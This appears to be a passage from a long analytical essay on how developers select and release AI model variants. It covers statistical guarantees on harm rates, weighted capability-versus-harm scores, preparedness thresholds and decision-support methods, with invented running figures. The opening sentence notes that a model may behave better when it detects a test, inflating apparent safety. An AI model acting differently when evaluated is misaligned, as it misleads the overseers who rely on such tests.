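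The guarantee applies only to harm as the grader labels it. If the grader misses a type of harmful response, or the model behaves better because it detects a test, the true harm rate in use could be well above 2% even if every step of the procedure was done correctly.

### How the methods performed in experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues checked the guarantee by repeating their procedure on many random splits of the same data. In one experiment, an image classifier could decline to label unfamiliar images. It could reject at most 5% of ordinary images, and its answers could omit the correct label for at most 1% of the rest. They allowed a 10% chance of breaking either limit. Over 1,000 splits, the selected settings broke a limit 10% of the time, so the procedure was neither too lax nor more cautious than necessary. This version of the procedure used graph-based testing, an extension of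 fixed-sequence testing. Each setting starts with a share of the allowed error, and when a setting passes, its share is added to those of its neighbours.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried to make BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, run faster without losing too much accuracy. They could drop words from the input, stop before the last layer, or remove some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Combining different levels of each gave 6,480 settings. Loss of accuracy stood in for harm, and speed for capability. The table shows how many times less computation the selected settings needed, averaged over ten random splits, when the limit on lost accuracy was 5 percentage points and the allowed error was 10%.

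| Task | Pareto Testing | All settings ordered by p-value | Graph-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 3.00 | 2.38 | 2.89 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 4.82 | 1.99 | 4.45 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2.18 | 2.15 | 2.16 |

The method in the middle column also splits the data and tests in order, but it doesn't restrict the list to the front. Many settings had similar accuracy but very different speeds, so it could use its tests on slow settings when faster ones were just as accurate. Pareto Testing's advantage was large for film reviews and tiny for the two question tasks. At a stricter limit of 2.5 points, graph-based testing did very slightly better on both question tasks.

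Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also tried picking the fastest setting that appeared to meet the limit. On the question–answer task, this broke the limit in more than 10% of 100 splits, while every method with a guarantee did so in less than 10%.

None of these experiments measured harmful responses from a chatbot. The proof of the guarantee doesn't depend on what the errors are, so the guarantee also applies to harmful responses if its assumptions hold. The efficiency gains may not carry over, because a developer with six variants has much less to gain from shortening the list than one with 6,480 settings. In the example, the gain of four capability points came entirely from the ordering. Dropping D made no difference to the ordered test, since D would have come after C anyway.

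### Later extensions

Pareto Testing computes the whole front, including variants that are far too harmful to pass and others too cautious for anyone to choose. This wastes training runs if each new variant requires one. In *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023) search only a region of interest, where settings are likely both to pass and to perform well. They set its boundaries from the limit, the allowed error and the amount of test data. They then use a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which setting to try next.

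The idea would suit a family with a dial, like the one Tsoi and Dönmez trained. With a 2% limit and 1,000 fresh prompts, a variant passes if its measured harm rate is 1.2% or less. A developer could use its remaining training runs on dial settings that it expects to score a little below 1.2%, instead of spreading them evenly from full helpfulness to full harmlessness.

Farzaneh and Simeone describe another extension, which uses a reliability graph to record what the developer already believes about the variants. An arrow from one variant to another means the first is probably safer. For example, a variant with an extra request filter should be no more harmful than the same weights without the filter. Testing starts with the variants that should be safest and follows the arrows, so it can explore several branches at once. If a variant fails, the procedure skips everything downstream of it.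 Wrong beliefs make the search less efficient but do not affect the error guarantee.

In one experiment, the goal was to find a short prompt with which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, would misclassify at most 20% of film reviews. The experiment used 100 candidate prompts and two sets of 1,000 reviews, one for building the graph and one for testing. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the prior beliefs by judging which prompt in each pair was more likely to work. Over 100 random splits, the graph method consistently found shorter prompts than Pareto Testing or Learn Then Test.

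The graph method gives a weaker guarantee because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of passing variants that are over the limit. If ten variants regularly pass and one of them is over the limit, the false discovery rate is an acceptable 10%. But the developer releases only the most capable variant, and if capability and harm rise together, that may well be the one over the limit every time. A developer that will release a single variant should control the family-wise error rate instead.

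The monograph also gives an example in which limits left out of the test were usually broken. In a simulated wireless network, two classes of traffic each had a limit on average delay. Over 100 splits, a method that controlled only the first delay broke the second limit 83% of the time, and one that controlled only the second broke the first limit 87% of the time. Pareto Testing with both limits controlled both delays. A developer that cares about hacking and fraud separately should include a limit for each in the test.

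All the methods so far fix the number of fresh prompts in advance. Ordinary p-values lose their guarantee if the developer keeps checking the results and stops as soon as a variant passes. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version that allows such checks by treating the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each prompt, it multiplies the stake by

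1 + μ(α − L),

where L is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and μ sets the size of the bet. If the variant's true harm rate is above α, the stake shrinks on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. The developer can therefore stop and pass the variant as soon as it gets there.

With a 2% limit and μ = 0.4, each harmless response increases the stake by 0.8% and each harmful response reduces it by 39%. A variant with A's harm rate on the fresh set would typically pass after about 550 prompts, and one with C's rate after about 1,600. Adaptive testing needs fewer prompts for clearly safe variants but can need more for variants near the limit.

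### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The moral case for limits is strongest for catastrophic harms, but those are the hardest to test statistically. A limit of 2% would be far too high for help with a biological weapon. To show with 95% confidence that a variant's rate of harmful responses is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 prompts without getting a single harmful response. Developers' frameworks for catastrophic risk therefore tend to set thresholds for what a model can do rather than how often it responds harmfully.

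Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but the model needs more protection. In September 2026, OpenAI announced Astra in *Path to Astra* as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release.

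The closest thing to a harm limit in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the requirement to minimise the risks "sufficiently", and people judge whether a model meets it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews two reports, including one on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Relying on judgement lets them consider evidence that no single score captures, but it also exposes their decisions to the pressure at release that a fixed limit is supposed to resist.

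Developers can change their thresholds under pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical cybersecurity threshold. A rewrite can make rules stricter, and two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra above the threshold. But a developer that writes its own limits can revise them when a model approaches them, so advance commitment is more convincing if an outside body has to approve changes.

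Developers may come to supplement thresholds with broader safety arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The eventual goal is a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. A limit on the harm rate could be part of such an argument. It is probably most useful for common, moderate harms, which a developer can measure with a few thousand prompts.

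### Where the limit comes from

Critics can fairly ask why the limit should be 2% and not 1% or 4%. METR's template leaves the benchmark limits blank for each developer to fill in, with a space to explain how the developer chose its thresholds for hazardous capabilities. But it recommends setting the limits for dangerous capabilities well below the scores of human experts and existing models. On BioLP-Bench, a biology benchmark, for example, the average expert scores 38.4%.

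Human experts are little help in setting a limit on harmful responses, but a developer could require its next model to have a harm rate no higher than its current model's. It could also derive the limit from the number of harmful responses it would tolerate. If it expected 50,000 harmful requests a month and would accept at most 1,000 harmful responses, the limit would be 2%. These figures are also invented, and the developer would still have to justify accepting as many as 1,000.

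Setting a harm limit above zero means accepting some harm in return for a useful model. This trade-off weakens the claim that a limit keeps harm and capability entirely separate. The practical argument for a limit still holds, because the decision maker sets it before knowing which variant will benefit.

The developer can also show how much the choice of limit matters. The table gives the lowest limit at which each variant would pass the ordered test, with the same fresh prompts and an allowed error of 5%.

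| Variant | Lowest limit at which it passes |
|---|---|
| A | 1.05% |
| B | 1.57% |
| C | 1.94% |
| E | 4.4% |
| F | 7.5% |

Any limit from 1.94% to just under 4.4% leads to C, so people who favour 2%, 3% or 4% would all release the same variant. A limit of 1.5% leads to A. The developer can use the table to check a decision but should not use it to choose the limit, because a limit chosen to let E pass would depend on the fresh results, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold.

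### When no variant passes

If the limit were 1%, even A would fail. Its measured harm rate is only 0.5%, but a variant with a true harm rate of 1% would do at least that well 6.6% of the time. The method would then recommend no variant. This may frustrate a developer whose safest variant is probably acceptable, but it follows from requiring evidence that a variant meets the limit. Under METR's template, likewise, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability must add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment until it can.

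The developer can respond to an abstention by gathering more evidence on A or by adding safeguards and testing the result as a new variant. Either way, it needs fresh prompts and has to account for the extra attempt. If it made ten attempts, each with a 5% chance of passing a variant just over the limit, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 40%. To keep the total within 5%, it could allow 2.5% for the first attempt and halve the allowance for each later one. The developer should decide on this schedule before the first test.

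Raising the limit after a failure would defeat its purpose. If the grader turns out to have counted harmless responses as harmful, the developer should correct the labels rather than raise the limit.

### The cliff at the limit

The rule accepts a model with a harm rate of 1.9% and excludes one with a rate of 2.1%, though the first is hardly better. The test also has a sharp cutoff, because C passed with 12 harmful responses and would have failed with 13. One more harmful response would have left users with a model that solves 66% of tasks instead of 70%. If C's true harm rate is 1.2%, it would fail about 42% of the time in tests of this size.

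The cliff in the test is easier to defend, because any rule that turns a count into a decision has a point at which one more harmful response changes the outcome. The developer also knows that the rule is much more likely to reject an acceptable variant than to pass one over the limit. Testing on more fresh prompts would reduce wrongful rejections without increasing wrongful passes.

The limit's sharp cutoff is a more serious problem, because the rule ignores harm altogether below it. The rule would select a variant with a harm rate of 1.2% over one with a rate of 0.1% if the first were a tenth of a point more capable. Few people who worry about harm would want that. The developer can avoid it by applying a second rule to the variants that pass, which the guarantee allows. For example, it might accept a more harmful variant only if each extra point of harm brings at least five points of capability.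 The developer would still choose C, which is four points more capable than B and only 0.3 points more harmful. But the developer would have to set an exchange rate between capability and harm, even if it applies only below the limit.

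## Putting capability and harm on one scale

An exchange rate can also do the whole job, with no harm limit at all. The decision maker states how many points of capability they would give up to lower the harm rate by one point. The developer then gives each variant x the score

S(x) = c(x) − λh(x),

where λ is the exchange rate and both measures are in percentage points, and releases the variant with the highest score. At an exchange rate of 5, C scores 70 − 5 × 1.1 = 64.5 and E scores 74 − 5 × 2.9 = 59.5, so C beats E. A score of this kind is called a weighted sum.

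### The case for stating a rate

Every release implies a range of exchange rates between capability and harm. Releasing C instead of E makes sense only if avoiding a point of harm is worth at least 2.2 points of capability. Releasing C instead of A also means accepting 0.7 more points of harm for eight more points of capability, so the developer's rate can't be above 11.4. If the decision depends on such a rate anyway, the developer may as well state it so that others can check and dispute it.

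Unstated exchange rates can also differ between decisions, which can leave a developer with less capability and more harm than necessary. Suppose a developer has two products with equal traffic and can use any of the six variants in either. A cautious team releases A and a bolder team releases F, so average capability is 68.5% and the average harm rate is 3.1%. If both teams had released C, capability would have been 70% and the harm rate 1.1%. Any shared exchange rate between 2.2 and 11.4 would have led both teams to C.

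A hard limit can also rule out a variant that barely exceeds it but is much more capable. Suppose another variant solved 95% of the tasks with a harm rate of 2.1%. Under a 2% limit, the developer would have to reject it and release C, which solves 70%, even though the new variant offers 25 more points of capability for one more point of harm. Anyone who prefers C to A has already accepted a much smaller gain in capability per point of harm.

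### Which variant wins at each rate

The table gives each variant's score at four exchange rates, using the invented selection-set results.

| Variant | Rate 0.2 | Rate 1 | Rate 5 | Rate 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.9 | 61.6 | 60.0 | **57.2** |
| B | 65.8 | 65.2 | 62.0 | 56.4 |
| C | 69.8 | 68.9 | **64.5** | 56.8 |
| D | 68.6 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 45.0 |
| E | 73.4 | **71.1** | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| F | **73.8** | 69.2 | 46.0 | 5.4 |

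Two variants tie when the exchange rate equals the gap in capability divided by the gap in harm. A and C tie at 8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 11.4, C and E at 4 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 2.2, and E and F at 1 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.34. A is the best choice at rates above 11.4, C between 2.2 and 11.4, E between 0.34 and 2.2, and F below 0.34. The decision maker doesn't need an exact rate, since people who favour rates of 3, 5 and 10 would all release C.

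A rate in points of capability per point of harm is hard to judge intuitively, so it helps to convert it into numbers of tasks and responses. Suppose the model receives 10 million useful tasks a month (also an invented figure) in addition to the 50,000 harmful requests assumed earlier. One point of capability is then 100,000 solved tasks, and one point of harm is 500 harmful responses. At an exchange rate of 5, preventing one harmful response is worth 1,000 solved tasks. C is the best choice if preventing one is worth between about 440 and 2,300 solved tasks.

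That range may be too high for help with a rude prank and is certainly too low for help with a biological weapon. A developer can give each type of harm its own rate and subtract all the weighted harms from capability, but it then has to justify several rates.

### Why B never wins

B is on the measured front, but it isn't the best choice at any exchange rate. B has four more points of capability than A and 0.4 more points of harm, so it beats A only if the rate is below 10 points of capability per point of harm. C has four more points of capability than B and only 0.3 more points of harm, so B beats C only if the rate is above 13.3.

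A chart with the harm rate along the bottom and capability up the side shows why. Variants with equal scores lie on a straight line whose slope is the exchange rate. The winner is the last variant this line touches as it slides up and to the left. That variant is always at a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The upper-left edge of the hull runs from A to C to E to F. At B's harm rate of 0.8%, the segment from A to C is at 66.6% capability, just above B's 66%.

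A harm limit of 1%, applied to the same measured scores, would select B, which the weighted sum skips. Skipping B is reasonable if the developer can serve C to a random four-sevenths of users and A to the rest, because the average harm rate would match B's and average capability would be 0.6 points higher. A developer that must release one variant to everyone can't do this, so skipping B may be a mistake. The 0.6-point gap is also much smaller than the standard error on B's capability, 1.5 points, so B may well be on the convex hull of the true scores.

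### When uncertainty should count

A weighted sum does not account for how precisely the developer has measured each variant. The expected value of c − λh is expected capability minus λ times the expected harm rate, so the width of the error bars does not affect it. Sampling error leaves some chance that E is truly better than C at an exchange rate of 5, but a decision maker who cares only about expected values would still release C.

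This is reasonable if each harmful response does about the same damage however many others there are. It fails if damage grows faster than the harm rate. Banks and police may cope with a trickle of AI-assisted fraud, for example, but not with a flood. Suppose damage is proportional to the square of the harm rate. Expected damage is then proportional to

m² + s²,

where m is the best estimate of the harm rate and s is its standard error. For C this is 1.1² + 0.33² ≈ 1.32. Now take a variant that gave one harmful response in a test of only 91 prompts. Its measured rate is also 1.1%, but its standard error is about 1.09 points, so the sum is about 2.40. Its expected damage is about 80% higher than C's, even though the two have the same measured rate. More testing of that variant could be worth paying for.

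If damage levels off as the harm rate rises, uncertainty about that rate lowers expected damage instead of raising it. For example, once dangerous instructions are circulating widely, another copy adds little damage. A developer that departs from the simple weighted sum should therefore explain how it thinks damage grows with the harm rate.

A curved penalty can also select B. If the developer subtracts k times the square of the measured harm rate, B scores highest when k is between about 7.0 and 8.3.

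### A published safety score

The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a composite score for safety on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the score, the Safety Index, as a weighted mean of two rates: the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers. Refusals count for more because of the kinds of harm involved. Write R for the first rate, K for the second and w for the weight on refusals. An arithmetic mean of this kind is

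wR + (1 − w)K, with w above one half.

The implied exchange rate is w ÷ (1 − w). At a weight of two-thirds, a model that refused one percentage point more of the harmful requests could answer two points fewer of the harmless ones and keep the same score. A model that refused everything would get two-thirds of the maximum score with an arithmetic mean at that weight, but zero with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low.

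The index draws on four public evaluations and one that Artificial Analysis built to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as offensive hacking, child safety, self-harm and weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This selection makes the weight easier to defend, because few people see any value in answering the harmful requests, but it also excludes the requests for which an exchange rate between capability and harm is hardest to agree on.

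The test conditions limit some comparisons. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services but runs models with downloadable weights locally, without safety classifiers. The results fairly represent what a determined attacker could do with each model. They are less informative about how safe an open model would be behind a company's filters, which would make it a different variant in the sense used here.

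The only capability the Safety Index includes is the willingness to answer harmless requests. The launch article plots it against the company's Intelligence Index, so readers have to make the trade-off themselves. The Intelligence Index is itself a weighted sum. In the version Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. The new version added two tests, upgraded three and dropped others, and the best proprietary model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, a gap that slightly different weights could close. A developer that states its exchange rate in points of such an index has to revise the rate whenever the index changes.

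### Combining a score with limits

Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Compass*, combine the weighted score with hard limits. Their framework is for organisations that choose among existing models, such as a hospital looking for an assistant that gives medical advice. It describes each model by a set of capability measures, which can include safety, and by its lifetime cost. Three groups then have a say:

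- Users get value from the capabilities, and how much depends on the task.
- Business leaders care about cost and may set a budget.
- Regulators, or the organisation's own governance staff, set minimum standards.

The organisation picks the model with the best balance of value and cost among those that meet every requirement. Safety can count either as part of the value to users or as a minimum standard.

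Digalakis and colleagues also derive the ideal model, assuming that value is a weighted sum and that the possible combinations of capability and cost form a smooth frontier. In that model, each capability measure is at its required minimum, at its maximum, or at a level in between that depends on the shape of the frontier. If a regulator raises a minimum that is already binding, the measures in between change too, so a stricter safety standard can reduce performance on measures the standard doesn't cover.

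If safety is in the first group, the organisation gets exactly as much of it as the rules require. For instance, in the running example, a developer with a 2% limit and an exchange rate of 1 would release C, but only because the limit rules out E. With an exchange rate of 12, it would release A with or without the limit.

Digalakis and colleagues tried the framework on general conversation, using human preferences from the PRISM dataset, and on healthcare, using grading criteria written by physicians. In both cases, the recommended models could differ materially from the models that rank highest on capability alone. The organisation still has to set the minimum standards and decide how much weight to give cost.

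### Pricing a delay

A developer can use the same kind of score to decide when to release a model. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, consider a model that helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. The developer can release it to everyone at once, give it to defenders alone for some weeks first, or withhold it from both sides. Its payoff is

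defenders' welfare − (cost per week of delay × weeks of delay).

The exchange rate between time and welfare is the amount of welfare the developer would give up to release the model to everyone a week sooner.

Landolt and colleagues estimate welfare by modeling a 48-week race between defenders and attackers over software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and users take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on which AI model each side has. Welfare is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small penalty for the defenders' work. One unit of welfare equals the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched.

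Defenders' welfare is −13.22 when both sides have Claude Mythos Preview. It rises to −9.47 if only defenders have it and attackers have the older Claude Opus 4.6. Giving both sides a better model helps defenders very little. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised defenders' welfare only from −13.79 to −13.22 and made attacks more frequent.

With two flaws and a welfare loss of 0.05 units per week of delay, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this head start adds 3.48 units of welfare and the delay subtracts 1.2, for a net gain of about 2.3.

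The weekly chances of success are educated guesses, which Landolt and colleagues got by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results and system cards. To test how much the results depend on these guesses, they drew 150 sets of values for each step from one model to the next and solved the game again with a single flaw. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

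| From older to newer model | Draws in which a head start was best | Median head start, in weeks | Mean welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 (8 to 36) | 4.06 (0.15 to 8.43) |
| o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 (9 to 25) | 2.94 (0.00 to 5.56) |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 (2 to 15) | 1.31 (0.00 to 2.71) |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 (9 to 15) | 2.17 (0.66 to 3.66) |

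These ranges are probably too narrow. All five experts were the same language model reading the same evidence, so they may make the same mistakes. The draws also keep the delay cost fixed, although Landolt and colleagues found no public data for it and chose a value at which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. In the Mythos case, some head start was better than none at every delay cost they examined, but the best length depended on the cost, so the evidence for giving defenders a head start is stronger than the evidence for making it 24 weeks.

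### Who gets to set the rate

A common objection to weighted sums is that they make a moral judgement look like a technical setting. A reader who sees that C scored 64.5 and E scored 59.5 may not realise that the result depends on someone's view of how bad harmful responses are. One reply is that a decision without a stated rate hides this judgement even more. That reply works only if the developer publishes the rate as well as the composite score, with the reasons for the rate and the range of rates that would lead to the same choice.

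Even a published exchange rate can mislead, because its meaning depends on the prompts in the harm test. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 crude harmful prompts that every variant refuses. All the harm rates halve, although no variant has changed. At an exchange rate of 3, this turns C's lead over E of 66.7 to 65.3 into a lead for E of about 69.7 to 68.4. Stating the exchange rate as solved tasks per harmful response in actual use avoids this problem, but the developer then has to estimate how often real users make each kind of request.

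The moral argument for harm limits is also an objection to weighted sums. The victims never agreed to the risk, so the developer has no right to trade harm to them for capability. Defenders of weighted sums can answer that any limit above zero also imposes some risk on the victims, and that a weighted sum at least gives the developer a reason to keep reducing harm below the limit.

Both points are correct, but neither explains why the developer should choose the rate. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their model, where the developer weighs its private cost of delay against defenders' welfare and so may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society. A regulator or other outside body could set the rate instead, or a law could make developers pay for the damage, which would bring their private costs closer to the social ones. For severe and irreversible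 harms, payment afterwards is a poor substitute for consent, and a limit set by outsiders seems better. A weighted sum is easier to accept for common, moderate harms, where the people at risk are often also users of the model.

### Trade-offs that move

Arguing about the exchange rate can also distract a developer from finding a better variant. The weighted sum only ranks existing variants, but a change in training may produce one with more capability and less harm.

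OpenAI reported such an improvement with GPT-5 in 2025. Its earlier models learned either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the request seemed. This works badly for dual-use questions, which can have innocent or dangerous purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the exact current and wiring needed to set off fireworks. The older model o3 treated the request as innocent and supplied the calculations. GPT-5 declined to give the details but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist.

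The new training method scores the response instead of the request. It penalizes responses that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations. It rewards safe responses for helpfulness, and a refusal can receive some of that reward if it offers useful alternatives. OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining failures were less severe.

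GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the new method. The controlled experiments are better evidence, though OpenAI ran both the comparison and the experiments itself. According to GPT-5's system card, the experiments showed the same pattern of milder failures, substantially more helpfulness and better safety, especially on dual-use prompts. A plain harm rate would miss the reduction in severity because it counts mild and severe failures equally.

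Merging models can also improve a trade-off, though the evidence concerns a different pair of measures, accuracy and calibration. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. That training had made every model they tested badly overconfident.

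Some merges were more accurate than both parents. A Llama-3.1-8B merge seven-tenths of the way from the base model to the tuned one correctly answered 33.0% of the questions in the science test GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, against 0.320 for the tuned model. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the merge's lead over the base model could easily be due to chance. Merges of larger Gemma models scored more than four points higher than their tuned parents on MMLU-Pro, a much longer test.

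These merges dominate the tuned parent on accuracy and calibration. They generally don't dominate the base model, because merging restores only part of the calibration that instruction training removed. They may not improve the trade-off between capability and harm. When Hu and colleagues tested safety, toxicity rose as the merge moved towards the base model, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. A developer that chose a merge for its accuracy could end up with a more harmful model than the tuned parent.

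A developer that improves its set of variants still needs an exchange rate to choose among those on the new front. The rate can also help it decide how much effort to put into improving the front. At an exchange rate of 5, reducing C's harm rate from 1.1% to 0.6% without changing its capability would be worth as much as 2.5 extra points of capability. The developer can compare that gain with the cost of another month of training.

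## Showing decision makers the front and letting them choose

A harm limit and an exchange rate both require the decision maker to name a number. A third view is that analysts should instead show the variants on the front with their scores and let the person accountable for the release choose.

### The case for looking first

Few people know how much capability they would give up to avoid a point of harm until they see the options. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) points out that even people willing to state weights find them hard to interpret, because a weight's effect depends on the units and ranges of the scores. Limits are also hard to set in advance. Someone might choose a 1% harm limit expecting to lose little capability, but on the selection-set scores in the running example, that limit means choosing B over C, giving up four points of capability to avoid 0.3 points of harm. After seeing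 both variants, the same person might have set the limit at 1.2%. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) makes the general point that people who work with actual solutions learn what is feasible and form realistic expectations.

Another argument for showing the front is accountability, as cancer treatment illustrates. A radiotherapy plan has to balance the dose to the tumour against the dose to healthy organs. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual practice, in which a planner works out the compromise and the physician often first sees the dose distribution when asked to approve it. The physician may accept a plan that meets the prescription even though another compromise would have suited the patient better. Müller and colleagues argue that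 physicians should make these trade-offs because they have the training for it. A board that receives one release candidate is in much the same position, because the analysts have already made the moral judgement and the board can only say yes or no.

### Preferences before, after or during the search

Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, distinguish three kinds of method by when the decision maker states a preference:

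- *A priori* methods ask before the search. Harm limits and weighted sums usually work this way.
- *A posteriori* methods approximate the whole front and then let the decision maker choose from it.
- Interactive methods alternate. The program proposes a solution, the decision maker responds, and the program searches again.

A developer with six finished variants can show the decision maker all of them. Interactive methods are more useful when the developer makes variants by adjusting a setting and each new value requires a training run. The developer could train at three values, show the results, and use the next run to explore the region that interests the decision maker.

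### Aiming at a reference point

In a reference-point method, which the systems analyst Andrzej Wierzbicki introduced, the decision maker names the scores they would like, whether or not any variant achieves them. Call these c\* for capability and h\* for harm. The program gives each variant the score

s(x) = min{ (c(x) − c\*) / 13, (h\* − h(x)) / 5.4 },

where 13 and 5.4 are the ranges of capability and harm across the measured front, in percentage points. The score is the variant's worse result relative to the two targets. The full formula adds a tiny multiple of the sum of both terms, which prevents a dominated variant from winning a tie. A session might go as follows:

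1. The decision maker asks for 72% capability and a 1% harm rate. No variant achieves both. C comes closest, with a score of −0.15, and the program shows it.
2. The decision maker wonders about more capability and asks for 74% and 2%. E now scores −0.17 and C −0.31, so the program shows E.
3. The decision maker sees that E's four extra points of capability come with 1.8 extra points of harm. They can accept E, return to C or try another target.

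The method can also return B, which is not the best choice at any exchange rate, if the decision maker asks for 66% capability and 0.7% harm. It still needs a common scale for capability and harm. Dividing by 13 and 5.4 treats a 13-point shortfall in capability as equal to a 5.4-point excess in harm, and the decision maker should know that.

Ceyhan tested a reference-point method with a language model as the decision maker and scored the model's choices with a hidden formula. With two goals and a linear formula, results varied by type of problem. When the task was to choose which items to pack within a limit, only 7 of 30 runs ended at the best available option, although the average shortfall was just 3% of the distance between the best and worst options. When the task was to divide items into groups, 19 of 30 runs ended at the best option, and the average shortfall was less than half a percent.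 No people took part, so the test shows how the search performs but not how a human would use it.

### Interactive decision maps

A chart of capability against harm is enough for two measures. With three or more, an interactive decision map can show the trade-offs in a form that resembles a topographical map:

1. The program computes which combinations of scores are attainable, counting any combination that an attainable one dominates.
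2. The decision maker chooses two measures for the axes, such as capability and harm, and a third for the contours, such as running cost.
3. For each of several cost limits, the program draws the front of the variants that meet the limit. A looser limit can only add options, so the curves never cross.
4. Sliders set limits on any further measures, and the whole map changes as the decision maker moves them.
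5. The decision maker clicks on a point on one of the curves, and the program returns the option that achieves it.

Suppose C cost $9 per thousand tasks and every other variant cost $6 or less (invented figures again). The curve for a $6 limit would leave out C and include D, because only C dominates D. A decision maker with a tight budget would see that D was worth considering. With six variants, each curve is a staircase with a few corners, and a table may be just as clear. The maps are better suited to problems with thousands of options and up to about eight measures.

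### Knee points

Many fronts have a knee, a point beyond which a little more capability brings much more harm. The knee is attractive because finding it seems to require no preferences. *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (2020) recommends showing decision makers only the knees, so that they don't have to compare a large number of options.

One common definition, used in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, joins the two end points with a straight line, and takes the point farthest from it. In the example the end points are A and F, and the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A variant's gap above the line is its rescaled capability minus its rescaled harm. (Measuring at right angles to the line would divide every gap by √2 and leave the order unchanged.)

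| Variant | Rescaled capability | Rescaled harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.308 | 0.074 | 0.234 |
| C | 0.615 | 0.130 | 0.486 |
| E | 0.923 | 0.463 | 0.460 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C has the largest gap, but it is only 0.026 larger than E's. A change of one standard error (0.53 points) in E's harm rate would shift E's gap by about 0.10, so we cannot tell from these data which of the two is the knee.

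The knee also depends on a hidden exchange rate. Ranking variants by this gap gives the same order as a weighted sum with a rate of 13 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 2.4, the slope of the line between the end points. C beats E at any rate above 2.2, so it wins narrowly. If the developer had never trained A, the end points would be B and F, the rate would be 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, and the knee would be E. The choice between C and E arguably should not depend on whether the developer trained a very cautious variant that nobody intends to release.

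Other definitions of the knee can give different answers. Giovannelli and colleagues describe one in which the knee is the option with the best weighted score for the most pairs of weights. With the rescaled scores and the weight on harm spread evenly from 0 to 1, E scores best for 35.5% of the weights and C for 34.6%, so E is the knee.

Giovannelli and colleagues note that no quantitative definition of a knee is widely accepted, and that most methods return a point near the middle of the front whether or not the trade-off there is sharp. They propose looking for the point where the largest local trade-off is smallest, but this requires a smooth front with known rates of change, which six separate variants don't provide. A knee is a reasonable place to start looking but a poor reason to release a variant, because the choice of definition and end points then replaces someone's judgement about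 harm.

### How many preferences favour each variant

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) makes that judgement visible by using many exchange rates instead of requiring one. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) describes the procedure and applies it to rankings of countries. A program draws the uncertain quantities, including weights and scores, from their assumed distributions, ranks the options, and repeats this many times. An option's acceptability for first place is the share of draws in which it ranks first.

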